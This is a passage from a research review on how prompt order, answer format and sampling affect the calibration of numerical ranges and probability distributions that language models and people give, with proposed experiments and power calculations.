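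These results don't transfer directly to a model's own estimate. Any shift toward an irrelevant number is an error, but a model's own median should influence its bounds, so an experimenter has to measure whether it influences them too much. The studies also measured the location of a single estimate rather than the width of a range, and the two don't always change together. In Block and Harper's experiments, another person's estimate pulled the middle of people's ranges toward it without consistently changing their width.

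### A model's own first answer

More relevant evidence comes from experiments that show a model its earlier answer. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models which of two latitudes was right for a city and then asked for a final choice. The second prompt showed either the model's first answer or "xx" in its place. It also either included the opinion of a fictitious second model or gave no opinion.

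Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its first answer was hidden and 13.1% of the time when it was visible. When it saw its first answer and got no advice, it never changed its answer. Without advice, its confidence almost exactly matched that of a perfectly rational observer when the answer was hidden, but it was overconfident by about 21 percentage points when the answer was visible. Seeing its own answer gave the model no new information about latitudes, so it should not have become more confident.

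Kumaran and colleagues tested whether the model was merely copying its first answer. In a very easy task, picking the even number out of two, they replaced that answer with the wrong one. The model switched to the correct number 74.5% of the time, so it was still using the question. When its first answer was hidden, opposing advice moved its confidence about 2.6 times as far as it should have, so the model was not resistant to advice in general.

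Part of the effect comes from where the answer appears in the conversation. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) gave six open-weight models multiple-choice questions with a proposed answer, placed in either the model's turn or the user's, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. They did this for all four options of each question, so most of the answers were wrong and many were not ones the model would have chosen. Depending on how they asked for confidence, it averaged 16 to 27 percentage points higher when the answer was in the model's turn. The effect varied widely across models. For confidence stated as a percentage, it was 35 points in Qwen3-30B but only 1.5 in Llama 3.1 70B.

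This suggests an easy experiment with intervals. The investigator could ask for a median, start a new conversation, and present that number as a colleague's estimate before asking for the bounds. If models are overconfident about quantities because the estimate is their own, the range should widen. The number would still anchor the range, but that should do little harm because the number came from the model itself.

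Labels can also lead a model away from its current answer. In *Who Flips?* (2026), seven models read an argument against the answer they had given. They abandoned the answer 7.1 percentage points more often when the prompt said the argument was their own from an earlier session. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) found a similar effect in moral questions, where models defended a position they had not originally preferred if the prompt called it "your" earlier judgment. The effect was much smaller in the five newer models the paper tested.

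Other results suggest that the tendency depends on the task. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) found little sign that models resist corrections to their own drafts when a program can confirm that the correction is right. This offers limited reassurance about estimates that no program can confirm, such as a bound on next year's silver deficit. Harshavardhan (2026), in *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models*, compared single answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 with answers that built on the same model's earlier output. The effect on confidence differed from model to model.

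The closest evidence on how numbers within one answer affect each other comes from *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024). A model scored summaries on four qualities, such as coherence and consistency, in a single response. A high score for the first quality tended to be followed by a high score for the next. When the researchers moved coherence to a later position, its scores agreed less well with those of human experts. This shows that numbers a model has just written can distort the next ones, and that their order matters. But the model was rating different qualities on a ten-point scale, while a median and its bounds describe the same quantity and should be closely related.

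Together, the experiments give some reason to expect that models, at least older ones, will report narrower ranges after writing a median. However, none of the experiments measured the width of a range, which is different from confidence in a choice.

### When reasoning settles the estimate first

Asking a reasoning model for bounds first may not stop it from anchoring on its own median, because it can produce one in its hidden reasoning before it states any bounds. This is especially likely when the model calculates its estimate. For example, a model that subtracts a silver supply of 1,050 million ounces from a demand of 1,150 million has a central value of 100 million before it has a range.

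*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) describes an extreme version of this process. The model first draws a hypothesis from everything it has learned, then writes reasoning that depends on the hypothesis, then states an answer and a confidence based on that reasoning. The reasoning rarely contradicts the hypothesis, because later text tends to agree with earlier text. This description is idealized, so the evidence for it has to come from elsewhere.

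Some of that evidence comes from *Therefore I am. I Think*, in which Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained a simple probe to predict from a model's activations whether it would call a tool, such as a search engine. In some cases the probe succeeded before the model had written any reasoning. When the researchers changed the activations to push the decision the other way, the model's behavior flipped in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and test, and the reasoning often justified the new decision. A yes-or-no choice about a tool is much simpler than a numerical estimate, so a model may settle on a median much later.

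*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) found that, on problems with a definite answer, a model usually went from having no clear answer to its final one within a single sentence of reasoning. Gemma 4 26B often reached that point after 13% to 23% of its reasoning, while gpt-oss-20b reached it after 43% to 68%. If the same happened with quantities, much of the text after that point would have little effect on the median, though it could still affect the bounds.

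Longer reasoning does not necessarily delay the first guess. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) measured where a wrong final answer first appeared in the reasoning on short factual questions. It appeared 45.7% of the way through at low effort and 17.2% at high effort, and then came up repeatedly. In one example, a model went from "maybe in 2005" to being fairly sure of the same wrong year. The percentages partly reflect length, since a guess made at the same point in a text 2.7 times as long would show about the same drop. The repetition is more worrying, because a repeated number has many chances to influence the bounds.

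Two more recent studies suggest that a model's first thought does not fix its answer. *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) took problems with many valid solutions, cut off the model's reasoning at different points, and let it continue from there. Most continuations ended in the original solution only when the cut came after a good part of the reasoning. For gpt-oss-20b, the typical share that did so reached 90% four-fifths of the way through. The share also jumped by 11 to 44 percentage points, depending on the model, when the model first tried out a complete answer. Writing down a candidate therefore seems to matter in itself, much as one would expect from the self-anchoring argument.

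*Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) interrupted models to ask for their current answer, using two wordings. In the first tenth of the reasoning, the two wordings produced different answers 54% of the time, compared with 16% in the final third. A model with a settled answer should have given the same one both times. An early number may therefore be one that the model produces only because it was asked. The same could be true of a best estimate requested before the model has done any reasoning, which is an argument for letting it reason first.

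None of these studies asked for a range, so we don't know how early a reasoning model settles on a median. A prompt that controls only the visible order will probably affect such a model less than it affects one that answers immediately.

### A point estimate before five candidates

Jhang comes closest to testing how question order affects numerical answers. The main task was to update a probability after reading a short story. For example, if 10% of parts are faulty, and a test flags 80% of faulty parts and 5% of sound ones, a flagged part has a 64% chance of being faulty. Bayes' rule gives the right answer, and the error is the distance from that answer in percentage points.

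In a pilot with only four stories per condition, GPT-4o-mini's average error was 10.9 points when it gave one estimate. When it gave five weighted candidates in any order, which the researcher then averaged, the error rose to 19.3. When it gave a single estimate before listing the five candidates, the error fell to 7.3 with the candidates in ascending order and 6.3 in descending order. A prompt that told the model to concentrate on the updated probability had a similar error of 6.4.

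The test used only four stories, and its conditions differed in two ways, because the point-first prompts also told the model to sort its candidates. These limits weaken what looks like a strong case for asking for a best estimate first. Jhang's larger follow-up used eight stories on each of five answer scales, which gave 40 answers per condition for each model.

| Model | One estimate | Five candidates | Point estimate, then five candidates |
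|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 11.1 | 13.2 | 9.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 15.7 | 21.1 | 19.3 |
| Nemotron 3.5 120B | 24.1 | 24.8 | 25.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.3 | 23.3 | 25.7 |

Most of the gain disappeared. Asking for a point estimate first gave better results than asking for five free candidates in two models and slightly worse results in three. For GPT-4o-mini, the improvement shrank from 12 points to under 2, and a single estimate did better than either method. The point-first prompt still made the format more reliable, reducing the share of responses with fewer than five candidates from 16.6% to 1.7%.

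Jhang then varied the two features separately in a preregistered experiment, with the analysis plan made public before the data came in. On average over four models, putting the point estimate first changed the error by −0.17 points, with a 95% interval from −1.6 to +1.4. This is good evidence against a large average benefit. GPT-4o-mini was not among the four models, so the experiment did not directly retest the pilot's most striking result.

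In another preregistered experiment, asking for weights made the models' estimates less accurate. When the prompt asked for a weight with each candidate, the average error on the stories rose by 2.75 points, from 7.75 to 10.5. On a second task, which presented the same facts as either success rates or failure rates, the error rose by 2.05 points and the gap between the two versions by 3.88. The request itself changed the numbers the models wrote, since averaging the same candidates with or without the weights made a difference of less than 0.1 points. Telling the models to work through the arithmetic reduced the error on the stories to 0.8 points, far lower than any arrangement of candidates did.

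The results on these problems show that adding a request can matter more than changing the order, so a comparison of orders has to ask for exactly the same things in both. But each problem has an exact answer that a model can calculate, and the score measures only how close the model's number is. The results therefore don't show how writing an estimate affects the width of a model's range for an uncertain quantity.

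### A clean test of order

No published experiment seems to have asked models yet for the same quantiles of the same numerical quantities, once with the median first and once with the tails first. It would not be difficult to run. The prompt would contain the question "What value does the quantity have a 5% chance of being below?" and the same question for 50% and 95%, and only the order of the three would change. The main comparison would be between the orders 50%, 5%, 95% and 5%, 95%, 50%.

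The experiment should test each order both in one call and in separate calls. The separate calls provide a baseline for the width of a range that no written median has influenced. In separate calls the two orders can differ only by chance, so any real difference between them would point to a fault in the experiment.

The experimenter should also run each of the four conditions with reasoning on and with reasoning off, which makes eight in total. If the company that runs the model makes the reasoning text available, the experimenter should record which number appears first in it.

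The questions should be ones the models can partly answer. If a model can give the exact answer, its range will hardly change with the order or form of the questions, and if the quantity is invented, the model has no information to base a range on. Figures published after the models' training would work well. Incoherent answers, such as a median below the 5% quantile, should stay in the data and count as results, because one order may produce more of them than another.

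Every question should go through every condition, because pairing makes the test much more sensitive. Suppose the tails-first order has 75% coverage and the median-first order 70%. Most questions will give the same result in both, and only the discordant ones, where one interval contains the truth and the other misses it, carry information about the difference. If 15% of questions are discordant, they must split into 10% that favor tails-first and 5% that favor median-first. The number of questions needed for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level is about

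n = (1.96 √d + 0.84 √(d − Δ²))² / Δ²,

where d is the discordant share, 0.15, and Δ is the difference in coverage, 0.05. This gives about 470 questions. With different questions for each order, the experiment would need about 1,250 per order. The 15% is a guess that a pilot should check. At 25%, the paired test would need about 780 questions.

Detecting a small effect takes far more questions. In Mandel and colleagues' experiments on people, putting the best estimate last had an average advantage of 2.6 percentage points. Detecting a difference of that size would take about 1,740 questions if 15% of them were discordant. Showing that order matters less with reasoning on than with reasoning off means comparing two differences, which takes roughly twice as many questions as detecting a single difference of the same size.

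Width is easier to measure than coverage because every question contributes. If the log of the ratio between the two widths has a standard deviation of 0.5 across questions, about 220 questions are enough to detect a 10% difference. A range that gets wider without containing the truth more often is not an improvement, so the experimenter should report widths and interval scores along with coverage.

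Comparing all the conditions would be more informative than any single comparison. If median-first ranges in one call are narrower than both tails-first ranges and the ranges from separate calls, writing the median first probably leads the model to give bounds closer to it. If both orders give narrower ranges in one call than in separate calls, answering the questions together matters more than their order. If an order effect appears with reasoning off but disappears with reasoning on, the model most likely chooses its median in the reasoning text, where the order of the questions has little influence.

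## Asking for a whole distribution in one answer

An investigator who wants more than a median and two bounds can ask for the whole distribution in one answer, then use software to calculate an interval at any nominal level without asking another question. The model still has to write its numbers one after another, so it may still matter whether the bounds or the best estimate comes first.

### Four forms of answer

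The table gives the lognormal belief about the silver deficit in four forms, each with a mistake that the form allows.

| Form | The silver belief in this form | Possible mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Quantiles | 5%: 50; 25%: 75; 50%: 100; 75%: 133; 95%: 200 | Quantiles out of order |
| Probabilities of bins | Under 50: 5%; 50–100: 45%; 100–150: 33%; 150–200: 12%; over 200: 5% | Probabilities that don't add up to 100% |
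| Mean and standard deviation | 109 and 48 | Giving the most likely value instead of the mean |
| Named distribution with parameters | Lognormal, μ = 4.605, σ = 0.421 | Giving μ in million ounces instead of on the log scale |

To recover the lognormal from the bins, an analyst adds up the probabilities from the lowest bin up. The totals are 5% below 50, 50% below 100, 83% below 150 and 95% below 200. The standard normal quantiles for these totals are −1.645, 0, 0.954 and 1.645. The analyst then plots the logarithms of 50, 100, 150 and 200 against these quantiles and fits a straight line. The line's slope, 0.422, is σ, and its height at zero, 4.606, is μ.

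Starting from a mean m and a standard deviation s, the formulas are

σ² = ln(1 + (s/m)²),

μ = ln m − σ²/2.

With m = 109 and s = 48, σ is 0.421 and the median is 99.8. This result depends on knowing that the curve is lognormal. A normal curve with the same mean and standard deviation has a 90% interval of 30 to 188 instead of 50 to 200, and it puts the probability of a deficit above 250 at under 0.2% instead of 1.5%.

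A model's quantiles can be out of order, for example if it gives 110 as the 25% quantile and 100 as the median. Software can sort the numbers, but that hides the inconsistency. Quantiles in the right order may still not fit the chosen distribution. The quantile prompt in OpenEstimate, the benchmark by Renda and colleagues, includes a sample answer that describes an average home price as lognormal, with quantiles of 280, 350, 420, 520 and 680 thousand dollars. No lognormal distribution has all five of these quantiles, because the lower ones imply a σ of 0.25 to 0.27 and the upper ones 0.29 to 0.32.

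If bin probabilities add up to 110%, an analyst can divide each by 1.1. A top bin of 10% then becomes about 9%, even if the error was in another bin. A separate problem is that an open-ended outer bin, such as "over 200: 5%", doesn't show how far the tail extends.

In a skewed distribution, the mean differs from the most likely value. The silver belief, for example, has a mean of 109 and a most likely value of 84. OpenEstimate's prompt for a mean and standard deviation conflates the two by asking for a "best guess (mean)" and describing it as the most likely value. If a model answered 84 with a standard deviation of 48, the resulting lognormal would have a median of 73 and a 90% interval of 30 to 175.

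Mistakes with log-scale parameters can produce enormous errors. A model that writes μ = 100 for the silver deficit has put the median at e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³ million ounces. Renda and colleagues warn about this in their prompt, using the example of a $30 item whose median price becomes 10 trillion dollars. An error that large is easy to catch, but a model that uses base-10 logarithms and writes μ = 2 gets a median of 7.4 instead of 100, which might pass unnoticed. Misreading units can also cause large errors. Renda and colleagues dropped Llama 3.1 8B from their main analysis because it misread units, which made its average error orders of magnitude larger than the other models'.

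Each form also sets the order of the answer. A list of quantiles from 5% to 95% starts in the lower tail, has the median as its third entry and ends in the upper tail. Asking for a mean and then a standard deviation puts the best estimate first. So does asking for the μ and then the σ of a lognormal distribution, because μ is the logarithm of the median. An experiment that compares these forms therefore changes the order of the answer as well as its format.

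### Bins widen people's intervals

Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010), in *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment*, showed people the full range of possible values, divided into bins, and asked for the probability of each bin. The probabilities had to add up to 100%. A program then built an interval by starting with the most probable bin and adding neighboring bins, or parts of them, until the interval contained 90% of the probability. The researchers compared these intervals with 90% intervals that people stated directly.

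| Quantity | People | Coverage, stated 90% intervals | Coverage, 90% intervals from bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature in Pittsburgh in a month | 103 | 73.8% | 88.3% |
| Temperature in Washington in a month | 116 | 29.2% | 73.9% |
| Years in which US presidents were first elected | 334 | 54.3% | 76.9% |

Coverage was higher with bins every time, and in the first experiment it was close to 90%. The intervals were also wider, at 32 degrees Fahrenheit instead of 24 for Pittsburgh and 36 years instead of 18 for the presidents. Their midpoints were no closer to the truth. The Pittsburgh result is weaker than it looks, because the true temperature was between 67 and 73 degrees on every day that people predicted, so any interval that covered that range was right.

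People also gave narrower intervals when the bins were finer. Those who saw 10 bins gave some probability to 4.2 of them on average, and those who saw 20 used 6.4, but the extra bins they used did not make up for each bin being narrower.

Bins may also change the shape of people's answers. O'Hagan objected that people using the roulette method spread probability too evenly. Crosetto, Filippin and colleagues (2019), in *Central tendency bias in belief elicitation*, found the opposite tendency. Their participants bid in an auction against a computer and knew that every bid in the computer's range was equally likely. Most of them still reported a peak inside the range when asked for the probabilities of the computer's bids. Eyting and Schmidt (2019), in *Belief Elicitation with Multiple Point Predictions*, suggest avoiding bins by asking for several point predictions at once, which also spares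 people from stating probabilities.

### More confidence with wider intervals

People may put probability in unlikely bins just because the bins are there. Suppose someone is certain that the silver deficit is between 50 and 150, and thinks all values in that range are equally likely. Her 90% interval should be 55 to 145. She is shown ten bins of width 50, from 0 to 500. She gives 38% to each of the two bins in her range and, to be cooperative, 3% to each of the other eight. The program then needs an interval from 0 to about 333 to cover 90% of the probability. This interval is almost four times as wide as it should be, although she is no less certain.

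In ten preregistered studies, Hu and Simmons (2023), in *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, asked people to predict sports scores or other people's preferences. Some also filled in bins to give a whole distribution. Everyone then reported confidence in the same way, by saying how likely their prediction was to be right, which usually meant within five points of the truth.

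In most of the studies that compared intervals, the intervals from bins were again wider than the stated intervals. But filling in bins usually made people more confident in their predictions, and they were already overconfident. In one football study, 37.7% of predictions were within five points, but people put the chance of this at 60.5% on average. In two basketball studies, filling in bins raised the stated chance by a little over five percentage points.

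Those two studies also tested why confidence rose. Some people only marked which ranges were possible, without giving probabilities, and their confidence did not change significantly, so assigning probabilities seems to be what raises confidence. Most people in Hu and Simmons's studies put more than half of the probability in the three bins nearest their prediction, and seeing it concentrated there may have reassured them. Another group marked the possible ranges before filling in the bins, and over 60% of them gave probability to ranges they had not marked as possible, as the woman in the silver example did.

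Wider intervals and greater confidence are therefore compatible. Putting a few percent in each distant bin widens a 90% interval, while putting a large share in the middle makes the best guess seem likely to be right. Haran and colleagues measured the intervals, and Hu and Simmons measured belief in the guess. Bins may still help someone who needs a 90% interval with better coverage, even if some of the probability in the tails doesn't reflect what the respondent believes. In that case, the interval could be better calibrated than one stated directly but represent the respondent's beliefs less faithfully.

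One result from Haran and colleagues suggested a real change in thinking. People who had already used bins for eight presidents gave wider direct intervals for the next eight, averaging 20.8 years, compared with 15.6 for people who had not used bins. Hu and Simmons ran a cleaner test of this effect and did not find it.

In a study of 1,816 people, Hu and Simmons also varied whether people gave a best estimate before or after filling in the bins. Compared with people who only gave an estimate, those who estimated first put their chance of being right 4.2 points higher and those who estimated afterward put it 4.6 points higher, so the order made no real difference to confidence. Estimates were 0.76 percentage points more accurate when they came before the bins or interval. This is the opposite of what Mandel and colleagues found, but it is barely significant. Chance probably played a part,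 because one of the estimate-first groups was more accurate than the estimate-only group even though both had done the same task up to that point.

### What people leave out of a distribution

People's distributions are too narrow even when they fill in every bin. Soll, Palley and colleagues (2023), in *Overconfidence in Probability Distributions*, distinguish two reasons for spreading probability out. If the question is how long a randomly chosen worker in Philadelphia takes to get to work, the answer is uncertain because commutes vary and because the person answering doesn't know exactly how they vary. Suppose commutes have a standard deviation of 15 minutes, and her estimate of the average could easily be off by 10 minutes. Her distribution should then have a standard deviation of √(15² + 10²), or about 18 minutes.

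Soll and colleagues tested whether people make this adjustment by asking 594 people about commutes, education, incomes, home prices and temperatures in American cities. They told about half of the participants the true median for each question. They used the Gini coefficient to measure how concentrated each distribution was. It is 0 if every bin gets the same probability and 1 if one bin gets all the probability.

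| | People's distributions | Real distributions | Concentration justified by people's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median not given | 0.437 | 0.403 | 0.212 |
| Median given | 0.433 | 0.406 | 0.266 |

People's distributions were about as concentrated as the real ones, so on average they had a fair idea of how much commutes and incomes vary. But they did not widen them to allow for their ignorance. Learning the median should have let them narrow their distributions, but it had almost no effect. Averaged over different numbers of bins, people's confidence was about 10 percentage points higher than their accuracy.

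Bins make people consider extreme values but don't supply this missing adjustment. That may be why coverage reached only 74% to 77% in two of Haran and colleagues' three experiments.

### Fixed values and a stretched range

Bins are a kind of fixed-value question, because the investigator chooses the values. Two earlier studies had found better calibration with fixed-value questions than with fixed-probability ones. Ferretti, Guney and colleagues (2016), in *Testing best practices to reduce the overconfidence bias in multi-criteria decision analysis*, compared the two kinds of question with 110 students in Turin.

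All the students first gave a lowest and a highest possible value. The fixed-probability group then gave a median and two points closer to the ends. For the fixed-value group, software marked the points 10%, 50% and 90% of the way along the range, and the students gave the probability that the true value was below each one. For a silver range of 38 to 266, those points are about 61, 152 and 243, and the lognormal belief gives them probabilities of 12%, 84% and 98%.

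About half of the true values fell outside the students' 90% ranges, when only 10% should have. The fixed-value group did slightly better, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Ferretti and colleagues think the gain was small because the students had first set the ends of the range too close together themselves, and dividing up the range didn't widen it.

The study also tested a step similar to the one in SHELF where the facilitator challenges the bounds. Some students were asked whether they could explain a true value outside their range, and to widen the range if they could. Others considered a bet in which they would lose €100 if the true value was below their lowest value and win €1 otherwise, and then a similar bet on their highest value. Only about a third of the answers changed. This counts against the idea that challenging the bounds makes up for the weak effect of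 asking for them first, although a question on a screen is easier to ignore than one from a facilitator.

People make formal mistakes too. The researchers removed 59 of 990 answers because the cumulative probabilities went down where they should have gone up.

Ferretti, Montibeller and von Winterfeldt (2023) ran a larger comparison in *Testing the effectiveness of debiasing techniques to reduce overprecision*. They added a third tool, software that automatically stretched the person's first range and then had the person give a new distribution over the wider one. The bets and the requests for explanations again did little. Stretching the range worked better, especially with fixed-value questions. It directly addresses the problem with the Turin students' ranges, because the person no longer decides where the range ends.

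An investigator could easily use the same procedure with a model by asking for a range in one call, doubling it with a program, and asking in a fresh call for the probability that the quantity falls below each of several values in the new range. The investigator should not use knowledge of the answer to choose those values. Bins from 0 to 500 million ounces reveal the rough size of the silver deficit, and the models in QuantSightBench had particular trouble with large numbers. Any improvement might therefore come from the hint rather than from the form of the question.

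### OpenEstimate's three prompts

OpenEstimate is the most direct comparison of these forms in models. Renda and colleagues calculated 178 averages and similar statistics from three sources: 43 from job listings on Glassdoor, 61 from PitchBook's data on company finance and 74 from a US health survey. One is the average weight of American adults who have diabetes and a blood mercury level within a certain range. A program chose these conditions at random, up to three per question, so a model is unlikely to have seen the answer in training.

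The models were not very accurate. Renda and colleagues compared o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, with an estimate based on five randomly chosen records, such as five patients. The model was closer to the truth on 74% of the health questions, 51% of the finance questions and 37% of the job questions. Still, using its distributions as a starting point and combining them with the five records gave a better estimate than the records alone about 70% of the time.

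Distributions were too narrow for health and company finance and too wide for jobs. In finance, even the best models needed about two and a half to three standard deviations on each side of the mean to cover 80% of the true values, whereas a calibrated normal distribution needs 1.28. The distributions for jobs might have been too wide because models gave the variation between individual salaries instead of their uncertainty about the average salary, which is much smaller. The prompts explained this distinction, but models could still have confused the two. That confusion would be the reverse of the one in Soll and colleagues' experiment.

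Renda and colleagues gave o4-mini and GPT-4o three prompts, each asking for a different form of answer: the parameters of a distribution directly, five quantiles from 5% to 95%, or a mean and standard deviation. They found no consequential difference in accuracy, calibration or CRPS between the prompts.

This result makes a very large effect unlikely, such as the 22-point gap in coverage between GPT-4o-mini's written intervals and intervals built from its token probabilities, but it doesn't rule out a modest one. If two prompts disagree about whether the truth is inside the interval on 15% of 178 questions, the margin of error for the difference in coverage is almost ±6 percentage points. For the 43 job questions alone, it is almost ±12 points. An effect like the 2.6-point advantage of putting the best estimate last in Mandel and colleagues' experiments would be too small to detect.

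The calibration measure was also nearly blind to the tails. It divides each distribution into quartiles and checks whether a quarter of the true values fall into each:

calibration error = |q₁ − 0.25| + |q₂ − 0.25| + |q₃ − 0.25| + |q₄ − 0.25|,

where q₁ is the share of true values in the lowest quarter of their distributions, and so on. If a prompt moved a model's 5% quantile from 50 to 30 and left its 25% quantile at 75, this error would not change at all. Chance adds noise as well. Over 178 questions, a perfectly calibrated model would have an average error of about 0.10 instead of 0.

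The three prompts had a lot in common, which may explain their similar results. All of them limited the model to a normal, lognormal or beta distribution, so the shape of the tails came from the same few curves. They also told the model to reason before answering, and the parameter prompt asked it to consider what range the value would fall in. A model that chooses a distribution while reasoning only has to translate it into the requested form. The quantile list started in the lower tail and the other two forms started with a central value, but the similar results are weak evidence about the effect of order because the model could have chosen its distribution before giving any of those values.

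### Five weighted answers instead of one

The form of a question does affect the probabilities models give for events. In an October 2026 study, Jhang gave models the caption of a photograph and asked how likely a statement about the scene was. In further calls, the prompt added a sentence that made the statement more or less likely. Models gave fewer extreme answers (at most 5% or at least 95%) when asked for five weighted estimates.

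Some of the reduction comes from averaging itself. Suppose a model gives 98%, 95%, 90%, 85% and 70%, with weights of 0.4, 0.25, 0.15, 0.1 and 0.1. The weighted average is 92%, which is less extreme than the highest-weighted answer of 98%. Averaging can also weaken the response to new information. The weighted average usually moved less in the right direction than the single answer did, by up to 13.7 percentage points. In 14 of the 15 model configurations, the highest-weighted estimate moved more than the weighted average. For Gemma 4 31B, the weighted average moved 2.9 points less than the single answer, while the highest-weighted estimate moved 0.6 points more.

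In a smaller test with two OpenAI models, the spread of the five estimates halved when the prompt no longer asked for weights, although the questions were the same. This makes the spread a doubtful measure of uncertainty. The study also has no true probabilities to compare the answers with, so it cannot show whether the less extreme answers were better calibrated.

### An audit of distributions for regression

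Statisticians have begun to use models' distributions as priors, the starting beliefs of a Bayesian analysis. Zou and Liu (2026), in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, audited this practice in November 2026 with Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The models estimated regression coefficients, which describe how much an outcome such as a house price changes with one feature when the other features stay the same. For each coefficient, the model gave a mean, a standard deviation and a one-sentence reason.

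The stated standard deviations were unreliable. Depending on the dataset and model, the resulting intervals contained between 10% and 100% of the true coefficients. Each dataset had only about six to ten features, so a single coefficient can shift coverage by 10 points or more, but chance cannot explain coverage as low as 10%. The same models, answering in the same form, therefore gave intervals that were far too narrow in some cases and wide enough in others, and a user with a new dataset would not know which to expect.

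When Zou and Liu replaced the feature names with labels such as "feature_1", Claude gave a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 every time. This is a textbook default and a sensible answer when a model has no useful information. It shows that whatever the model contributed came from the feature names.

Many of the errors arose because the models tended to report how the outcome changes with a feature on its own, when the question was about the feature's effect with the others held fixed. Bigger houses cost more partly because they are often in richer areas, so price rises more with size across all houses than among houses in similar areas. A narrow interval around the first number can easily miss the second. Rewording the prompt did not solve this problem, and errors were highly correlated (0.92 to 0.99) across repeated answers, paraphrases and the two companies' models. Zou and Liu had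 more success when they kept the model's mean and used the regression data to set the standard deviation, which cut the harm from a wrong mean about fourfold in one comparison.

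## Building a distribution from repeated answers or token probabilities

An investigator can measure a model's uncertainty about the silver deficit without asking for a range, by asking for a single number many times in separate calls, so that the model never sees its earlier answers. The investigator then sorts the answers to estimate quantiles. A common rule is to treat the kth lowest of n answers as the k/(n + 1) quantile. With 20 answers, the lowest is roughly the 5% quantile and the highest roughly the 95% quantile, so the full range serves as a 90% interval.

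The prompt doesn't ask for quantiles, so their order can't affect the result, and there is no stated median to anchor the bounds.

Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasters*, used this method with GPT-3 and Llama 2. They wrote a series of past values as text, had the model continue it about 20 times, and took the median of the continuations as the forecast. Requeima, Bronskill and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Processes*, drew 50 numbers for each prediction and used them to calculate a 95% interval. In both cases the prompt contained data whose scatter the model could imitate. A question about silver that the model must answer from general knowledge provides no such data, so good results on these tasks may not carry over.

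Order can matter again when a model predicts several quantities in one text. Requeima and colleagues had three models predict a set of points in ten random orders, with each prediction depending on the ones before it. The order made little difference, and every order gave better predictions than predicting each point separately. But the experiment only varied the order of different points, so it doesn't show whether order matters when a model gives the median and tails of one quantity.

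### How many answers the tails need

Each answer has a 95% chance of missing the lowest 5% of the model's distribution. The chance that twenty independent answers all miss it is therefore 0.95²⁰, or 36%. The chance that they all miss the lowest 5%, the highest 5%, or both is 60%.

| Number of answers | Chance that all miss the lowest 5% | Chance that all miss the lowest 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 36% | 82% |
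| 50 | 8% | 61% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% |
| 300 | under 0.1% | 5% |

Suppose a model's answers followed the lognormal belief about silver, which has a 5% quantile of 50. The lowest of 20 answers would fall between 31 and 63 nine times out of ten. With 100 answers, the estimate of the 5% quantile would usually be between 43 and 58. Fitting a lognormal curve to the 20 answers would narrow the range from 31–63 to about 39–63, but the choice of curve would then determine the shape of the tail.

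Drawing more answers doesn't help if the distribution itself is wrong. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) tested models trained for forecasting rather than chat, and estimated their quantiles from 500 samples. For two of them, Chronos-T5 and Sundial, over a tenth of the true values fell below the 1% quantile, when only 1% should have. A third model, Moirai-Base, did much better with the same number of samples.

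### Temperature and favorite numbers

The spread of the answers depends on the temperature, which the investigator chooses. When a number spans several tokens, the software applies the temperature to each token rather than to the whole number, so a low temperature can make the most likely answer rare. Suppose a model writes one digit at a time and, at a temperature of 1, answers 95 with a probability of 40% and 105, 110, 120, 130, 140 and 150 with a probability of 10% each. The most likely answer is 95, but the most likely first digit is 1, with a probability of 60%. At a temperature of 0.1, the model starts with a 1 about 98% of the time and answers 95 only about 2% of the time.

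Epstein and colleagues describe a way to choose the temperature using questions with known answers, which is to try several values, such as seven between 0.2 and 1.5, and keep the one with the best interval score after a penalty for low coverage. They did not run the procedure because of its cost. Collecting 100 answers to each of FermiEval's 500 training questions at seven temperatures would require 350,000 calls. Requeima and colleagues found that temperature had surprisingly little effect on performance in their tasks, perhaps because the data in the prompt largely determined the answers.

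Models also overuse certain numbers. When models graded student essays in *CBEval* (2024), they gave multiples of 5 more often than other scores, and 65 out of 100 most often. If a model rounded answers drawn from the silver belief to the nearest 50, about a quarter of them would be 50, and so would the 5%, 10% and 20% quantiles.

Asking the model for a random draw from its distribution may replace one bias with another. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, Ansari (2026) asked models for a random number, and the instruction-tuned models gave multiples of 10 at most 12% as often as uniform random sampling would. Raising the temperature doesn't solve the problem, since *Deterministic or probabilistic?* (2025) found that models still avoided certain numbers at very high temperatures.

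### Consistent answers can be wrong

The spread between answers measures how consistent a model is. A model that answers 100 every time has no spread, even if the true deficit is 170. If its answers scatter around 100 with a standard deviation of 10, the average of 100 answers has a standard error of 1 but is still about 70 too low.

Requests for random numbers are a useful test because the right amount of spread is obvious. A model that picks evenly from 1 to 30 gives each number about 3.3% of the time. When Ansari started instruction-tuned Gemma 3 4B's reply with "Answer: ", the model chose 17 with a probability of 1.000. In all 15 pairs of models that Ansari compared, the instruction-tuned version chose less evenly than the base version, which lacked that training. Gruver and colleagues found GPT-4 less well calibrated than GPT-3 and thought training on human feedback was the likely reason.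 A chat model's answers may therefore agree because of this additional training rather than because it has good information about the quantity.

Repeated choices between named options can also lack spread. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (Huang, Diggans and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot in which the model almost always chose the same option when asked repeatedly for a single choice, although it stated broad distributions.

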